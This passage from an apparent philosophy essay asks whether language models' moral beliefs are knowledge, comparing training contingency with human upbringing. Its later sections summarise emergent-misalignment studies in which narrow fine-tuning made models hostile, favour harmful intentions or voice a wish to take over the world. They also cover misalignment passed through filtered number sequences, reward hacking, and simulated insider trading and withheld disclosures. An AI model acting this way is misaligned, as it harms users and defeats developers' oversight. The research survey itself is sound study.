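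We can check the conversion against one experiment that reports both a correlation and a count of changed verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all in the UK, to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, which the formula converts into 27% reversals, but only 14% of the verdicts reversed. Part of the gap comes from people who moved to or from "neither", since the formula puts everyone on one side or the other. Uneven splits between the two sides probably account for some of the rest. The converted figures for families may be too high for similar reasons.

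### Noise in people

The 14% of verdicts that reversed within a week are noise, which we need to subtract from the disagreement between twins. The rate ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and averaged 12% when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked a third time. Few of these reversals look like considered changes of mind, since people who had changed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of changing it again by the third.

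People waver much less when the answer seems obvious. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three contested choices, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Allowing for differences between participants, two answers from the same person to the same choice would conflict about 1% to 2% of the time on the easy choices and 17% to 20% on the contested ones.

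One way to remove this noise is to assume that everyone has a settled view and is equally likely to give a stray answer. If d is the chance that answers from two people conflict, and w is the chance that two answers from one person conflict, then the share of pairs whose settled views differ is (d − w)/(1 − 2w). The denominator corrects for disagreements that stray answers hide. On one contested kidney choice, 63% of answers favoured one patient, which makes d about 47%. With w at about 20%, the formula gives 44%. Most of the disagreement between those people was therefore real, even though each wavered a good deal.

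Only random inconsistency should be subtracted as noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people, who changed their answers to the same choice 6% to 20% of the time. Some participants' answers varied apparently at random. Others changed how they decided, relying on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If someone has changed her method, her two answers may reflect two settled views, and subtracting the difference hides a real flip.

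### Noise in models

Researchers usually ask a model the same question three times and report how often the answers were not unanimous. When three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous they split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs conflict, and we have to multiply the reported figure by two thirds. For Madur's models, the yes-or-no verdict varied on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios, which makes a conflict rate of at most 5%. For the four older models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested on Reddit quarrels, the same step gives roughly 3% to 9%. (That is slightly too low, because there were five possible verdicts.)

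On average, those four models agreed with one another on only 71% of the quarrels. Of the 29 points of disagreement, about 5 are the average noise from repeating the same question, which leaves around 24 that noise can't explain.

Some models have no steady answer from which noise could be subtracted. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in simulated jobs. In one, a customer of a financial service asks how it uses personal data, and the model's instructions discourage it from answering directly. When the different wordings of this dilemma are pooled, two answers from the same model would conflict more than 40% of the time for six of the nine models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always disclosed the information, and Kimi K2.6 withheld it 85% to 90% of the time. A conflict between those two models reflects a real difference, but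 one between two of the erratic models might be only noise.

A model's noise also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less probable word. Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1, placed in a simulated trading job, engaged in insider trading in 5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53% at 0.6. People have no such setting, so a comparison has to state the model's temperature, and the sensible choice is the one users get.

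Retesting a person is also a harder test of consistency than repeating a prompt to a model. A week after the first session, the person may be tired or in a bad mood, while the repeated prompt is identical. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a change of mood by placing short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, over 30% less likely on average to follow the moral rule. The larger GPT-4.1 showed no clear effect in several of the tests. Repeating an identical prompt therefore understates a model's noise compared with retesting people, at least for small models.

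Newer models may be steadier. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of winning 20 game tokens, and estimated the sure payment each model valued as much as the gamble. When they repeated the question, the estimate typically moved by less than 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and by 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Among OpenAI's models, later generations were mostly steadier than earlier ones. But Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the trend to models calculating which option pays more on average, and that kind of calculation can't settle moral questions such as whether a dying adult may be helped to die.

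### The three test beliefs

The table puts the three beliefs on this scale. "Real" marks a figure computed directly from measurements on the question itself, and "illustrative" marks one that depends on an assumption or on figures from other questions. "Blank" means nobody appears to have measured the quantity.

| Belief | What changes | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | Nearest case: an identical twin, or another seed | Illustrative: 22% to 27%, or 11% to 18% after removing noise | Blank. Illustrative: about 0% if 60% of raters are in favour, 50% if raters split evenly |
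| Assisted dying | Another adult in the same country, or 40 other raters from the same pool | Real: 41% | Blank. Illustrative: under 1% if 71% of the pool is in favour, 32% if 55% is |
| Assisted dying | Another era | Real: 55%, comparing 1947 with 2024 | Blank: Talkie, trained on text up to 1930, gave answers on both sides |
| Slavery | Nearest case, or the same country | Blank. Illustrative: 2% if one adult in 100 accepts it | Blank. Illustrative: about 0% |
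| Cruelty to a child for fun | Any of these | Blank | Blank |

The twin figures use the correlations for abortion and gay rights, but their 14% retest noise comes from the trolley-style dilemmas. People have often made up their minds about abortion, so 14% may be too large, which would make the corrected range too low. The 1947 figure counts everyone who didn't say yes as an opponent. The model figures assume the strongly trained, initially undecided model described earlier.

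On assisted dying, the human figures are all well above zero, while the model's range from nearly zero to about 50%. If the raters leaned clearly one way, a model's verdict is less likely than a person's to be reversed by chance.

It is hard to show that error rates about slavery are low, for either people or models. Even on the easiest kidney choices, people contradicted themselves 1% to 2% of the time. If a survey found that 1% of adults excused slavery, researchers would have to ask them again to learn how many had misread the question. Models are easier to check, since a developer could rerun post-training 59 times and ask each resulting copy the question a hundred times. But this would only test the effect of changing the random seed in post-training.

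The row for cruelty is empty, and I would not fill it with a zero. I see good reasons to expect a very low flip rate for both people and models, but no count supports this yet.

### Where the numbers mislead

An identical twin is a much nearer alternative to a person than another company's model is to a given model. So if the identical twins' 22% to 27% and the 10% for models from different companies were otherwise comparable, the models' advantage in stability would be even larger than the more than twofold difference between the figures.

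The figures are not otherwise comparable, because the questions differ. The 10% depends on the mix of scenarios. It would have been 23% with equal numbers of agreed and disputed scenarios, and it was about 46% on the disputed ones alone. The twins answered questions on which Americans were deeply divided, so the 46% figure is the closer match, and by that measure the models look less stable than the twins. Settling the comparison would require figures for people and models on the same question, in the same words.

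The last mistake is to treat the range of beliefs in a population as the range of beliefs each member could easily have held. A country might consist of two isolated valleys of equal size, where everyone in one supports assisted dying, everyone in the other opposes it, and no family ever moves. Two random citizens would disagree half the time, yet no one in either valley could easily have believed otherwise. The 41% for Americans is less misleading, since American children do grow up among people who disagree. But it is still based on actual adults, many of whom had childhoods that a given supporter could not easily have had.

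A survey can also make beliefs look safer than they are. Suppose a minister chooses one ethics textbook for every school by tossing a coin, and all the pupils believe what it says. A survey would find no disagreement, although each pupil could easily have believed the opposite. This mistake is easier to make with models than with people. A million conversations with one chatbot may produce a million matching verdicts, but they all come from a single training run and count as one case. Models from five companies count as more than one case, but probably fewer than five, because the companies' choices are not fully independent.

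## Whether the objection proves too much

If a model's moral beliefs aren't knowledge because different training would have changed them, people's beliefs may fail to be knowledge for the same reason. Plantinga replied to Hick in this way, noting that his own upbringing seemed to have given him both his religion and his belief that racial intolerance is wrong. The parity argument extends this reply to machines.

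1. If a model's moral belief is not knowledge because different training could easily have reversed it, then a person's moral belief is not knowledge if a different upbringing could easily have reversed it.
2. On many moral questions, a different upbringing could easily have reversed a person's belief.
3. So on those questions, if the objection shows that models lack knowledge, it shows that people lack it too.
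4. People do know the answers to some of those questions.
5. Therefore the objection is unsound.

To reach its conclusion, the argument needs an example of a moral belief that somebody clearly knew to be true but could easily have lacked. Without one, it shows only that people and models either both have such knowledge or both lack it. Examples are surprisingly hard to find. An American's view of assisted dying could easily have been different, but I doubt that anyone knows the answer. Nearly everyone today knows that slavery is wrong, but few of them could easily have thought otherwise.

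The best candidate is probably an early abolitionist such as John Woolman. He could easily have grown up in a slaveholding Quaker household, so his belief that slavery was wrong was unsafe on any fairly coarse description of his method. Yet it seems harsh to say he didn't know it, and if he did, the objection proves too much.

### Accepting scepticism

A critic of AI moral knowledge can accept that people lack moral knowledge too. The most sweeping version of this view is that nobody knows even that it is wrong to be cruel to a child for fun. The contingency argument can't support that by itself, because it needs evidence that the belief could easily have been different, and there is hardly any such evidence about cruelty for either people or models. Sweeping scepticism may also undermine its own premises. Bogardus points out that Kitcher's argument against religious belief applies equally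 to Kitcher's belief that the argument is sound. Likewise, philosophers disagree about whether knowledge requires safety, and a sceptic who had studied with different teachers might have rejected the requirement.

A narrower scepticism covers only beliefs that could easily have been the opposite. A supporter of assisted dying whose belief is of this kind would have to say that it is permissible but that she doesn't know whether it is. Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, holds that endorsing such a combination is irrational. If so, the supporter should give up her belief as well.

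An example from Clarke-Doane and Baras suggests a milder result. A mad scientist rolls a die and will put your brain in a vat unless it lands on six. It lands on six. When you learn how close you came, you don't stop believing that you have hands, although you could easily have been deceived about them. On an account they discuss, evidence that a belief is unsafe counts against the belief only if it also gives you some reason to doubt that the belief is true. Learning about the die gives you no such reason, but the supporter of assisted dying has one, because thoughtful people around her disagree and she can't easily explain why they would be the ones in error.

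Narrow scepticism applies equally to people and models, but it is a bigger problem for people, who have to decide such things as how to treat their own dying parents. A model can set out both sides of a moral controversy without taking a side, as OpenAI already instructs its models to do. The view also oddly implies that a schoolchild today who has never thought about slavery would know that it is wrong, because nobody nearby could have taught her otherwise. Woolman, who spent years arguing about it with slaveholders, would not have known.

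### The atomic clock

Bogardus would avoid these consequences by denying that knowledge requires safety. In his example, Smith's office contains the world's most accurate clock, an atomic clock with a delicate radiation sensor. This morning somebody left a radioactive isotope near it. The isotope may decay at any moment, and when it does, it will freeze the clock at 8:22. By luck it has not decayed when Smith walks in at 8:22, reads the clock and correctly believes that it is 8:22. She could easily have walked in a minute later and read the same time from a frozen clock, so her belief is unsafe. Unlike the explosives under the bridge, the isotope is still a danger when she forms her belief. But Bogardus finds it obvious that she knows the time, since the clock was working properly when she looked.

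Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, gives a general way to construct such cases. Someone forms a belief using the best method we can imagine, and the method is in danger of malfunctioning but does not.

A defender of safety can reply that Smith's method was reading a *working* clock. If the clock had frozen, she would have been using a different method, so her actual belief was safe after all. Clarke-Doane and Baras observe of their brain-in-a-vat example that such a reply will always be available while philosophers disagree about how to tell methods apart. But the word "working" excludes every case in which the clock is wrong. A defender of AI moral knowledge could likewise describe a model's method as answering with sound weights, and then no amount of variation between training runs would count against the safety of its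 beliefs. It would be more honest for the defender of safety to insist that Smith was lucky and didn't know the time, although few people would find that convincing.

Still, the clock example helps the case for models less than it seems to. We credit Smith with knowledge because the clock is excellent, and we know it is excellent because engineers can compare it with other clocks. But nobody can check a method of forming moral beliefs, human or artificial, without relying on moral beliefs at some point. If we drop the safety condition, we have to ask instead whether the method is good, and neither Woolman's defenders nor a model's can easily show that it is.

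John Hawthorne's "swampwatch" example bears on random seeds. He imagined a perfect duplicate of the world's most accurate wristwatch that formed when molecules happened to come together in the right way, and he was inclined to say that someone who wears it knows the time. Bogardus doubted in 2013 that many readers would share this intuition, but in 2016 he reported sharing it himself. If Hawthorne is right, an arbitrary origin doesn't prevent knowledge as long as the product works reliably. A model that owes its good moral judgment to a lucky seed would be in the same position as the watch, but so would a person who owes hers to a lucky combination of genes. Denying the safety condition therefore doesn't favour either side.

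### Whether basic moral beliefs could easily have been different

One could also keep the safety condition and deny that it threatens the most basic human moral beliefs. Some evolutionary arguments seem to show that it does, but they imagine creatures with the lives of bees or termites. Such creatures are a remote alternative to us, so the examples don't show that any human being could easily have held their moral views. Darwin suggested in 1871 that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". E. O. Wilson and Michael Ruse wrote in 1985 that if we had evolved to live like termites, we would find it moral to eat the dead and disgusting to bury them.

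Clarke-Doane and Baras argue that evolutionary explanations give us no reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe. Debunkers most often rely on the claim that the best explanation of our moral beliefs doesn't imply that those beliefs are true. Even if that claim is correct, it gives us no reason to think that the moral truths or our beliefs could easily have been different. Debunkers such as Sharon Street even suggest that evolution was bound to give us some of these beliefs whether or not they were true. So if our beliefs are true, the evolutionary explanation is no reason to think that we could easily have been wrong.

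The argument matters because of a principle they defend, called Modal Security. Evidence can count against a belief by showing that it is false, or undermine it by showing that something is wrong with how we came to hold it. According to Modal Security, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. If evolutionary explanations give us no such reason, they do not undermine our moral beliefs.

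Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, give an example of this kind of defence, which they go on to attack. Survival is good, and feeding children helps them survive in every nearby case, so feeding one's children is good in every nearby case. Natural selection favours parents who believe this, because their children are more likely to survive. So people believe it in every nearby case too, and the belief is safe. A debunker might call it cheating to rely on the moral premise that survival is good. Korman and Locke think that complaint is mistaken, because a ban on using any challenged belief would leave us with no beliefs.

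This defence works only where evolution leaves little room for variation. As Klenk notes, it protects fundamental beliefs, such as that survival is good, but many common moral beliefs may remain open to doubt. Cultural evolution is the main reason. Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong pointed out that competing groups have developed different moral systems to solve the same problem of keeping a society functioning. Clarke-Doane and Baras cite Barkhausen's work on the contingency of moral evolution in their concession about processes that could easily have run differently.

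Slavery illustrates the concession. Some societies lasted for centuries with slavery and others managed without it, so the need to hold a society together didn't settle whether people accepted slavery. Every society that anthropologists have checked seems to value helping kin, but people who share that value can still disagree about whom they may enslave. The evolutionary defence may therefore protect the belief that cruelty to a child is wrong, at least where the child is one's own or a neighbour's, but it can't protect Woolman's belief about slavery or anyone's belief about assisted dying.

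Natural selection has never acted on language models in this way, since they don't have to raise children to pass on their views, but it did act on the people who wrote their training text. Any large collection of human writing, from any century or country, includes many parents who love their children and hardly anyone who thinks children should starve. A model trained on human text therefore inherits the constraint indirectly. Changing the sample, the language or the collection date would hardly loosen it, so on the most basic moral questions the model's beliefs look about as safe as ours.

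However, the inherited constraint is easier to remove from a model than from a person. A government that declared it wrong to feed children would not persuade many parents, because their attachment to their children doesn't depend on what they have been told. A developer can change a model's weights after it has learned from human text, and even narrow training on insecure code made GPT-4o recommend violence. This response to the parity argument therefore slightly favours people. On questions that cultural evolution left open, a model might be better placed than a child, since it learns from many societies at once. But post-training then favours some of those societies' answers over others.

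### Exempting beliefs reached by reflection

Woolman didn't simply absorb his neighbours' opinions, since many of them owned slaves. Perhaps the contingency argument applies only to people who passively accept what they were taught. Bogardus offers Hick this exemption, which would cover both Hick's religious pluralism and Plantinga's belief about racial intolerance. Bogardus suggests that Plantinga can "just see" that racial intolerance is wrong, and that this sort of insight could not easily be mistaken. The exemption could also answer Peter van Inwagen's question to Hick about political beliefs. People disagree so much about politics that their ways of forming political beliefs must mislead some of them. Someone who thought her politics through may still know a good deal about it, though someone who merely absorbed her politics as a child may know little.

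It is hard to say who has reflected enough. Bogardus notes that if the standard is so high that only philosophers meet it, the argument undermines an implausible number of beliefs, including those of many religious sceptics. It undermines almost nothing if almost everyone meets the standard. Hick once estimated that people's religion depends on the accidents of birth in about 99% of cases, and that figure would require a very high standard.

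Even a sensible standard would give strange results in ethics. Most people have never reflected on whether cruelty to a child for fun is wrong, and would be puzzled if asked to, but many have reflected carefully on assisted dying. If only reflective beliefs escaped the argument, a philosopher might know whether assisted dying is wrong while a ten-year-old didn't know that it is wrong to torture her brother. Thoughtful people also reach opposite conclusions about assisted dying, so reflection on it can easily go wrong.

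Whether reflection can correct a bad start depends on how moral judgment works. According to the account Bogardus calls representationalism, every moral judgment depends on some intermediate mental state, such as a feeling of disgust or a gut reaction. According to rationalism, people can grasp at least some moral truths directly. Bogardus thinks reflection is little help if representationalism is true, because it only processes what those states supply. A brain in a vat could reflect on its false experiences for years and never discover that they were false. If rationalism is true, reflection can involve direct insight, which does not depend on how evolution happened to shape our feelings.

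The reasons models may seem to be clear cases of representationalism also apply to people. A model that reasons before it answers uses the same weights it would have used to answer at once, and in Madur's tests the extra reasoning changed few verdicts. A person who reflects likewise relies on convictions she already has. To exempt people but not models, one has to claim both that people perceive some moral truths directly and that no model can. The first claim is controversial among philosophers. The second is rarely argued for, and the fact that models learn from text isn't enough to support it, since people also learn much of their morality from what others tell them.

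### The missing explanation

Korman and Locke think that safety is the wrong test. Suppose you have been asking a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, who has a crush on you. When you realise that it is a toy, you should drop the resulting beliefs. Defenders of Modal Security would say this is because you could easily have been wrong. Korman and Locke think the correct explanation is simpler, namely that you have learned that the facts about who has a crush on you had nothing to do with your beliefs.

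To separate the two explanations, they need a belief that is safe but has no such connection to the facts. Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and believes that a proton caused it. He believes this because Martians told him that protons cause such streaks. The Martians had done no physics and just liked the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology guarantees that they like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. The laws of physics guarantee that protons cause such streaks. So Jack could not easily have been wrong, and he can work this out himself. But once he learns where his belief came from, he clearly should give it up.

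Another case is closer to AI. Neora lives in a computer simulation and believes in an all-powerful deity. She learns that the simulation's designers could create conscious inhabitants only by giving them a strong disposition to believe in such a deity. She could not easily have believed otherwise, and if there is an all-powerful deity, nothing could easily have prevented it from existing. So, given what she believes, her belief is safe, but it would be irrational for her to keep it.

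Suppose, similarly, that a developer finds that chatbots sell well only if they oppose assisted dying, and it discards every model that doesn't. Every model it could easily have released would then oppose assisted dying. If opposition happens to be correct, the released model's belief is safe relative to those alternatives, but its correctness is a coincidence, because customers' preferences explain the belief and the moral facts may not. Strong post-training can have a similar effect when it turns a 60% majority among raters into a verdict that the model would reach whatever the random seed.

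Korman and Locke have trouble stating their own requirement exactly. It can't be that the fact you believe must itself explain your belief. If you see a fire in the fireplace, you can reasonably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, though the smoke did nothing to cause your belief. They suggest that the explanation must involve facts about the same subject, such as the smoke you have seen coming from chimneys before. But the belief that the sun will set in the west is partly about the future, and no future fact explains it. They need an account of subjects on which the future doesn't count as a subject of its own, and they leave this for later work.

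Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that our intuitions about missing explanations come from ordinary cases. If you hallucinate a glass of water, the lack of a connection to any real glass matters because hallucination is an unreliable way to find out about water. They handle cases like Jack's by describing the method more broadly. In their example, Aya gets her beliefs about prime numbers from a random number generator that, by stipulation, gives the same correct answers in every possible case. They suggest that we distrust her beliefs because we think of her method as trusting random number generators, which usually gives wrong answers. By the same reasoning, Jack's method would be believing people who choose their words for the sound, which would often mislead him about similar questions. This reply is reasonable, but it again depends on choosing the description of the method that gives the desired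 result.

Klenk rejects Modal Security for another reason. On his view, knowledge is an achievement, so the believer's success has to be due to her own cognitive abilities. A belief can be perfectly safe without meeting that condition. If a company trains a model to refuse anything involving forced labour, and the model learns only this rule, the company deserves most of the credit for the model's correct verdict. A child who repeats what her parents say about slavery is in the same position until she can explain why slavery is wrong.

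Moral realists who adopt Korman and Locke's test have to explain how moral facts could influence anyone's beliefs. Korman and Locke mention several views that try to explain this. Wrongness might be a natural feature, such as the suffering an act causes, which certainly affects what people believe. God might know the moral facts and have guided evolution so that people would come to believe them. Or people might grasp moral facts in something like the way they see objects. Realists who think moral facts cause and explain nothing would have to conclude that neither people nor models have moral knowledge.

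If moral facts explain some human beliefs, they can also explain a model's beliefs indirectly. Suppose that the suffering of slaves helped convince Woolman, that he and other abolitionists wrote about it, and that a model learned from their writing. The model's belief then depends on the moral facts in much the same way as the belief of a student who read the same books. But a longer causal chain has more steps at which this dependence can fail. If raters condemned slavery only to protect the company's reputation, their ratings would not help connect the model's belief to the moral facts, although the pretraining text still might.

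### What disagreement adds

A believer who escapes the objection from safety may still face one from disagreement. Bogardus models this objection on Kitcher's complaint against religious belief. The objection is that you might easily have reached a different answer by the same method, other people have done so, and it isn't clear that you are better placed than they are. Suppose your thermometer reads 70 degrees and your neighbour's reads 80. You can't favour yours simply because it is yours. Bogardus considers this the most forceful version of the contingency argument. It doesn't rely on the premise that knowledge requires safety, so the atomic clock case doesn't refute it.

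You would have almost as much reason to distrust your thermometer if there were no neighbour and you learned only that it could easily have read 80 in the same room. Bogardus thinks that merely possible disagreement is more troubling the more easily it could have happened, and that actual disagreement is the limiting case, since it "so easily could have happened that it did". On this view, disagreement is evidence that a belief is unsafe, though imperfect evidence, as the example of the two isolated valleys showed.

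But disagreement also raises the question of whether either side has reason to trust its own judgment more, which safety does not address. Woolman had independent grounds to discount the slaveholders' opinion, since they profited from slavery. So although his belief was unsafe, he had reason to trust his own judgment over theirs. This seems a better explanation of why he knew slavery was wrong than the claim that he could not easily have thought otherwise.

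Supporters and opponents of assisted dying usually have no such decisive reason to discount each other's views. A user has even less basis for choosing between two models that disagree only because of their random seeds. Both models learned from the same text and the same raters, so neither can have had better evidence or a more honest teacher, and the user could only examine how each of them reasons about the question. The closest human case is identical twins who grew up together, but even they have had different friends and read different books.

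Bogardus excuses people who are blamelessly unaware of such facts. That would cover a villager who has heard only one view of assisted dying, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, because its training text is full of disagreement about the question.

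## Features of training that make model beliefs more or less fragile

Even if contingency counts equally against people and models, some feature of training could make a model's beliefs easier to overturn than a person's. Such a feature matters for safety only if it changes how easily the believer could have reached a false verdict. For example, the common objection that a company owns the model and profits from it bears on safety only if ownership makes a false verdict on slavery or assisted dying more likely in some nearby case.

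### Bad examples that spread

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples affects its general conduct. In the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, GPT-4o became hostile after fine-tuning on answers that put security holes in the user's program without a warning. Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the model's answers afterwards even included a wish to take over the world.

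The misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the change did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so faulty code alone does not explain it. One explanation, which Costa and Vicente (2026) describe and extend in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training makes a helpful assistant the default. Slipping security holes into a customer's program fits a malicious character better than the helpful assistant, so training on such examples pulls the model towards the malicious character. On this explanation, the educational examples lack that effect because writing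 faulty code for a class is still helpful.

The change affects a model's stated values as well as its conduct. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then asked the models to choose between decent and harmful intentions, such as avoiding harm as a side effect of their actions or accepting it if it served their goals. The original models never chose the harmful option. Models trained on the wrong trivia answers chose it about 92% of the time, and models trained on insecure code chose it about 19% of the time.

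Costa and Vicente had models from four families play 100 different characters and answer a 30-item moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per item. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The answers also became less consistent. The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave ratings at least four points apart when asked the same thing again for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, while the original model never did.

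The model gave these answers in character, and Costa and Vicente don't treat them as its own morality. But the answers suggest that misalignment can leave a model without settled views rather than with settled bad ones. By the working test for belief, such a model has lost its belief about slavery instead of acquiring a false one, though a user who asks it for advice is no better off.

### Which models, and how much training

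Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on twelve openly available models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two seeds for each, and had every model finish 240 neutral sentences three times. Another model scored the endings for alignment from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

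The table shows how many points lower each model scored after insecure code than after secure code. "Base" models have had pretraining only.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
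| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Only two of the twelve models became misaligned with both seeds. Three more changed significantly with one seed but not the other. This difference is partly due to the significance threshold, since a loss of 1.34 points in one model was not significant while a loss of 1.02 in another was. Still, a researcher who had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B once, with the first seed, would have reported that it was immune to misalignment.

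Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), and every consistent case had more than 200 billion parameters. The leading assistants are probably at least that large, which suggests that they are susceptible too. But small models can also be affected. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a model of only three billion parameters on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Between 27% and 35% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. The difference is most likely due to the training data, because bad advice to a person resembles the everyday questions in the tests much more closely than bad code does.

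The amount of training matters too. After 8 of its 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill with no measurable loss of alignment. By stopping early, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid misalignment in five of the seven runs that produced it, while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the schedule by which a Qwen model learned risky financial advice. They found no schedule that taught the lesson equally well and left the model clearly better aligned. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training examples more closely. The two results are compatible, because stopping a little short of full training can help even if changing the schedule seems not to.

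Superficial features of the training data can also determine whether a model becomes misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that recasting the same content from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse, significantly lowered misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Forty sound examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had almost no effect, as if the model had become immune. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the risky advice misaligned the model again.

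The length of an answer about investments is morally irrelevant to whether it is wrong to hurt people. A model whose general decency depends on such a detail is exposed to a kind of luck that is hard to find in human upbringing.

### Whether such fine-tuning is a nearby case

A developer who wants a helpful assistant doesn't train it on deliberately sabotaged code, so the original experiment describes a fairly remote case. Some other causes of misalignment could occur more easily. For example, eight hundred wrong trivia answers could get into a training set through one badly checked file. Zhang and colleagues found that real answers from an online chemistry forum caused broad misalignment. The lowest-voted answers caused more of it, but even the highest-voted ones caused some, and a developer might well choose those because they look like good data. Costa and Vicente also list reward hacking,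 in which a model learns to score well in training by cheating, among the known causes. This can happen without anyone planning it.

A developer who reads the training data might not see the problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote only sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed any sequence containing a number with a sinister association, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). A model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so one misaligned model could affect its successors in this way without anyone noticing.

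However, the relevant counterparts are models that a developer could easily have trained and released. A developer would probably notice an assistant that threatens people with guns, but one that gives misaligned answers to 6% of certain questions is easier to miss, particularly if the developer tests other questions. So the possibility of releasing an assistant whose views were ruined by a narrow batch of data seems neither remote nor very close.

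A business can pay to fine-tune a commercial model on its own documents, or download an open model and fine-tune it itself, but few businesses test the result for its views on cruelty. Misalignment is a nearby possibility for these models whenever the documents contain bad advice. Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model's answers less repeatable. In Costa and Vicente's experiments, training on secure code reduced repeatability by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code.

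Emergent misalignment also threatens different beliefs than the other influences do. A different corpus, group of raters or seed puts the belief about assisted dying at most risk, because people disagree about it. The emergent misalignment experiments undermine the most obvious moral commitments, such as not wanting to harm people. None of them tested whether models think cruelty to a child for fun is wrong, but a model that prefers harm when it serves its goals might well give the wrong answer. Later training may therefore change a belief that would survive almost any change in the original training.

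### Comparison with adult conversion

Adults sometimes change their whole outlook, too, as some of Islamic State's foreign recruits probably did. Such a conversion can change someone's views on many subjects at once, as happens in emergent misalignment.

Conversions like these usually require months of contact with other believers, and most adults' views stay stable for years. The closest human parallel to narrow fine-tuning may be a brain injury or a drug that alters someone's character, and most people are at little risk of either in a given year. In this respect, a model's beliefs are less safe than an adult's if the model is still in training or its owner may train it again.

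The change is also easier to reverse in a model than in a person. When Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned their trivia models again, this time on correct answers to the same questions, the models chose the harmful intentions only 9% of the time. Their conduct recovered less fully. On prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, the harmfulness of the largest model's worst answers fell from 0.80 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two smaller models' scores stayed well above their starting points. Rao and colleagues' result also leaves open whether the corrections would work as well with answers of other lengths.

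Fine-tuning a copy of a model does not change the original. An adult who converts can't be restored to her earlier self, but a developer can delete a misaligned model and go back to the saved weights. A misaligned copy on someone else's computer is irrelevant to whether the original model could easily be wrong about cruelty today. But it matters a great deal to whether the assistant a user meets next month could easily be wrong, because that assistant may be a copy somebody has trained further.

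### One decision, many copies

A child learns about right and wrong from her parents, grandparents, teachers and friends, so one of them can be badly mistaken without ruining her judgment. But a chatbot's developer can make one decision that changes the moral verdicts of every copy it runs.

Spreading the influence across several people could matter. Suppose nine people influence a child, each has a 10% chance of teaching her that some wrong is acceptable, and she believes the majority. If the nine are independent, the chance that at least five mislead her is about 0.09%, compared with 10% if one person decides for her.

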